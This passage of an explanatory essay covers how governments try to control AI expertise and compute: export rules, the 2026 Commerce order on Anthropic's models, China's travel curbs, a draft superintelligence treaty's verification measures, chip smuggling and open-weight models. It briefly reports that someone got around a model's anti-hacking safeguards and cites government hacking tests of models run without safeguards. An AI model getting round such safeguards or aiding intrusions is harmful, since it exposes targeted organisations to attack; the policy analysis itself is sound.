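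The support engineers kept complicated machines running alongside the customer's own staff, a skill that is hard to write down. But China lost access to new machines at the same time, so nobody can say how much losing the engineers mattered. Chinese firms kept advancing. In 2023 they produced a 7-nanometer chip for Huawei's phones, which was more advanced than many observers had expected. By 2026 Chinese companies had 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. That share is a poor measure of how good the Chinese chips are, because it partly reflects the rules, which keep the best American chips out of the market.

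The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described the 2022 and 2023 restrictions as current. But it covers chips and equipment, so it is weaker evidence that the government still enforces the restrictions on people in their original form.

### Foreign colleagues in American laboratories

American export law also covers conversations inside the United States. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national there, the law treats this as a "deemed export", and the company may need a license first. The rule is a response to the kind of brain drain that Carrigan complained governments had neglected, in which foreigners come to learn and then go home.

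On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied the idea to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which covered any "'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and it called the order disproportionate. Because it could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

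Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning.

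The legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered it new for the department to treat a model, or access to one, as subject to export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

The episode matters most for foreign staff. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June, according to reporting by The Information described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The article argues that the government should publish clear rules for vetting foreign staff according to the sensitivity of their work. It takes the security problem seriously, since someone who tests whether a model can help build a biological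 weapon may see dangerous information. But if laboratories had to exclude people by nationality, they would lose trusted staff, some of whom would presumably take their skills to competitors abroad.

### China's travel limits

China has tried to keep its experts from leaving. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any foreign trip. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the authorities chose people based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Beijing had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, university researchers and executives of state companies.

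That September the government began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes new rules, in effect since September 15, that allow exit bans on people the state considers a danger to industrial or technological security. These rules are public, but the reports about AI staff rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many staff the limits affect.

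One reason for the concern was Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected with the case.

Russia had also kept people with security clearances from leaving, and in 1999 Saddam forbade scientists to quit their posts. China's policy may work in the short run, because a relative at home is a strong reason to come back. But an ambitious engineer who expects the limits could move abroad early in his career, before the authorities consider him important. Chinese firms may also find it harder to recruit people who don't want to end up on the list.

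### Limits on research in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt, possibly for decades, the development of AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. The writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which believes that such AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. They admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

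The draft would ban the largest training runs, in which developers build a model by feeding data through thousands of chips. It would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think the limits on chips would fail without it.

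To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. An official from a researcher's home government could sit in on interviews to prevent mistreatment. That may be a problem, because scientists interviewed in Iraq had little reason to speak frankly with an official of their own government in the room.

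The draft deals better with another failure in Iraq, where the UN had the right to take scientists and their families abroad but had not arranged asylum for them. It would oblige countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and travel documents, keep their names secret, and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. The drafters cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. These protections would still depend on whistleblowers leaving the country, which a government running a secret project would try to prevent.

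*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including code reviews, sting operations and lie detectors, though Scher concedes that lie detectors have not been scientifically shown to be reliable. Another is to pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would be best at finding secret projects. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for surveillance or political repression. A list of AI researchers would carry the same risk as the list of Iraqi experts, whatever its original purpose.

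The drafters cite the Moscow science center as a precedent both for tracking experts and for paying those who might lose their jobs under the agreement. The relevant article does not set up a fund for this. A fund that paid 5,000 researchers a hypothetical salary of $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about three times the total the Moscow center had committed to projects by 2010. Rich governments could afford this, but they would be competing with employers who want the same people. The Moscow center was competing with institutes that paid about $100 a month, often late.

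Moving researchers into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is also problematic because safety researchers use many of the same skills as people who make models more capable. Some of their results also make models more useful. Civilian grants to the Soviet biological institutes caused a similar problem by helping scientists maintain their weapons skills. A job in medical AI would take someone further from the restricted work. Without an agreement, a company that lost a researcher to safety work could hire another.

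### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match the commitment.

These evaluators resemble the auditors in the draft agreement, but the auditors would have much more authority. The American and Chinese governments would provide them, and a company presumably could not send them away. Scher compares them to the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges are voluntary, and either company could withdraw or narrow its own if an evaluator caused trouble.

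The auditors would also have the clearer task of finding out whether anyone is doing forbidden research. No agreement now forbids any, so an evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can only judge whether the company's models are dangerous or its safeguards inadequate, and tell others. This could still be useful, because someone who works beside the staff every day may hear concerns that no company report would mention. How much outsiders learn will depend on who picks the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may publish what they find. UNSCOM had a similar problem with inspectors on loan from governments, whose loyalty to the UN was sometimes hard to prove.

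### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the best-known case for focusing on compute, the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. It compares compute to uranium and gives four reasons why governments can control it.

- **Detection.** A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, even before counting cooling. Only about 140 data centers in the world were of the largest size in 2023, by one estimate. Some could still be underground or inside other industrial buildings.
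- **Exclusion.** The owner of a chip can shut out a user by disconnecting it. Nobody can take back a published method, and the American government failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict a new method of encryption.
- **Counting.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed. There is no comparable measure of a researcher, since counts of publications and citations favor older people and some fields over others.
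- **Supply.** A few companies control the steps that matter. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and that only ASML builds the machines for printing them.

The 2024 study adds that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what governments can do to people. Chips have no rights, so wrongly seizing one is a less serious mistake than wrongly detaining an engineer.

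Control over chips also gives governments some influence over people. According to the study, many university computer scientists have moved to companies partly because universities cannot afford enough computing power. German rocket engineers responded to similar incentives when West Germany expanded its test site and gave them work at home. If researchers go where the chips are, a government can influence where they work by controlling chips, without keeping a list of experts.

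### How well chip controls hold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, calling the American chip rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But the paper notes that the rules alone give officials no way to check where a chip goes after its sale, notice a shipment passing through a third country, or stop a banned buyer from renting computing power over the internet.

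Smugglers have used these gaps. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two people in California with sending restricted chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. On October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, who is charged with sending servers worth more than $300 million along the same route with false papers. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, describes both cases and cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At about $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues give for a leading Nvidia chip, $1 billion would buy 32,000 chips. Smuggled chips probably cost more and went to many buyers, but 32,000 is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates are needed to train a leading model.

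Despite the smuggling, the controls made chips harder to get. Buyers had to pay middlemen and wait, and many probably could not get chips at all. Investigators found these cases through shipping and payment records, though months or years later. Better tracking may help. Nvidia has built software that can check a chip's location, and a US House committee passed a bill in March 2026 that would require such checks (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

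A harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Barnett reports estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The critical mass of uranium does not shrink in this way. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that inspectors monitor every group of more than 16 chips, the limit in the draft agreement. Sixteen chips will be enough in about six years if the need falls by a factor of 3 a year, or in about a year and a half if it falls by a factor of 60.

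This is why supporters of chip controls also want some control over researchers. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort spent on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 percent would stretch six years to about sixty. Progress would probably slow by less, since the remaining researchers might be the most determined.

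It would also be hard to enforce the ban by watching chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight leading chips. No inspector could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas were useful. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, or train a model across many small sites.

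### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

AI expertise seems at first to be about as concentrated as nuclear expertise. The AI figures below come from Scher and colleagues, and the nuclear figures come from earlier cases.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Good American bomb designers, late 1980s | 50 |
| People the head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust to develop a leading model | fewer than 150 |
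| Surviving Iranian scientists on Israel's list, 2025 | 100 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who did the central work on Soviet weapons | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

The main difference is the number of possible replacements. American bomb designers needed about five years beside senior colleagues before they were useful, and only a few laboratories could train them. An AI company can recruit from tens of thousands of people who already do similar work. The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate based on the author lists of company papers, some of which name hundreds of contributors. Those lists also make AI researchers much easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists were, but they don't show who was essential.

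AI staff also move easily between employers and countries. A Soviet designer in a closed city needed permission to travel, and few employers elsewhere could use his main skill. An AI engineer can do similar work for a competitor, a bank or a start-up in Singapore, which is why both Washington and Beijing have started to worry about AI engineers moving abroad. A program that paid people to stay in one place would have to outbid these employers.

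Open publication weakens controls on experts further. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. AI researchers, by contrast, have published many of the methods behind current models, and programmers share code freely. The large companies now publish less, and AI probably involves some tacit knowledge too, such as a feel for which small experiments will still work at full size. But Scher expects secrecy to keep outsiders only several months behind the leading companies, whereas Pakistan needed several years to master parts of a bomb design it already had.

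AI staff work for private companies, while almost every weapons scientist in the earlier cases worked for a state. This makes AI staff easier for governments to reach in some ways. Naura and the American toolmakers feared penalties and changed their employees' work within days, and one letter to Anthropic affected all its foreign staff. But companies can lobby against rules that hurt them, as the industry did before the executive order of June 2026. A government that depends on a few companies for its most advanced technology may hesitate to keep their best people from working.

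A bigger problem for redirection is that the AI work that worries governments is already civilian. The same model that writes a company's software may also help an attacker break into its computers. The Soviet biological institutes are the closest parallel, but even in that case officials could name the activity they wanted to stop. AI researchers disagree about which results would be dangerous, and the draft agreement leaves a technical body to decide much of that later.

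Finally, no treaty forbids a country or company to build more capable AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to build nuclear weapons, and the inspectors in Iraq could demand interviews because the Security Council had required Iraq to disarm. Without a similar ban, an inspector could ask an AI researcher only about promises made by the researcher's own employer or government. The United States could act alone in October 2022 because it had authority over its own citizens and controlled much of the chip industry, but it has no such power over a Chinese engineer in Hangzhou.

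### When the skill is in the model

Governments focus on weapons experts because of their tacit knowledge, but AI companies are now moving some of their staff's skill into software. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its products and research systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or noticed that a result was wrong. Scher also thinks people still matter in AI research, although he expects the balance to shift substantially within several years.

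A model that can do a researcher's work is much easier to move than the researcher. Barnett writes that the files for the most capable open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A government that ordered a company to delete such a model could probably never prove to other countries that every copy was gone. Killing or hiring away the people who trained the model would leave the copies working.

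Some companies publish these files for anyone to download, which is called releasing open weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of British and American government tests comparing its hacking ability with that of closed models, which users can access only through the companies that own them.

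| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it took full control of a target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins to that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and what an ordinary customer can use is probably smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. Although Kimi K3 is still behind, anyone with enough hardware can use it, and travel limits and license rules for engineers don't change that.

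The June order to Anthropic was one attempt to deal with this. It treated access to a model somewhat as older rules treat access to an expert, and it could work only because Anthropic kept both models on computers it controlled. According to Scher, one advantage of the shift from people to models is that closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. However, a copied model is harder to find than a person.

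### Force against data centers and people

None of the proposals described here calls for violence against AI researchers. The draft agreement comes closest. If a country or company were about to build superintelligence, member states could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its hardware and facilities. The draft does not list researchers as targets. It provides for legal penalties against people who do forbidden research, and a footnote suggests that governments consider whether the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence could become a crime against humanity, which would be tried in court.

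Bombing a data center could still kill the people who work there. The draft tells states to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a looser standard than the duty in war to avoid excessive civilian harm. It cites Israel's attack on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent without mentioning the scientists who died. It also relies on a right to strike first in self-defense. UN experts rejected a similar claim when Israel made it against Iran.

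Even someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has no legal basis for extending this argument from buildings to researchers. Killing a company's employee in peacetime is murder, and a researcher who breaks no law is not an imminent threat to anyone. The forecast is also disputed. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. By that estimate, an attacker would most likely be killing people to prevent an extinction that was not going to happen.

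Violence would probably also achieve little. If an AI researcher were murdered, his employer could recruit a replacement from a far larger pool than SPND could, his published methods would still be available, and the models he had worked on would keep running. Governments would have good reason to move the work to guarded military sites, where it would be harder for evaluators and inspectors to monitor. Attacks would also frighten AI researchers, who would be most of the whistleblowers and interview subjects that every proposal for checking AI research needs.
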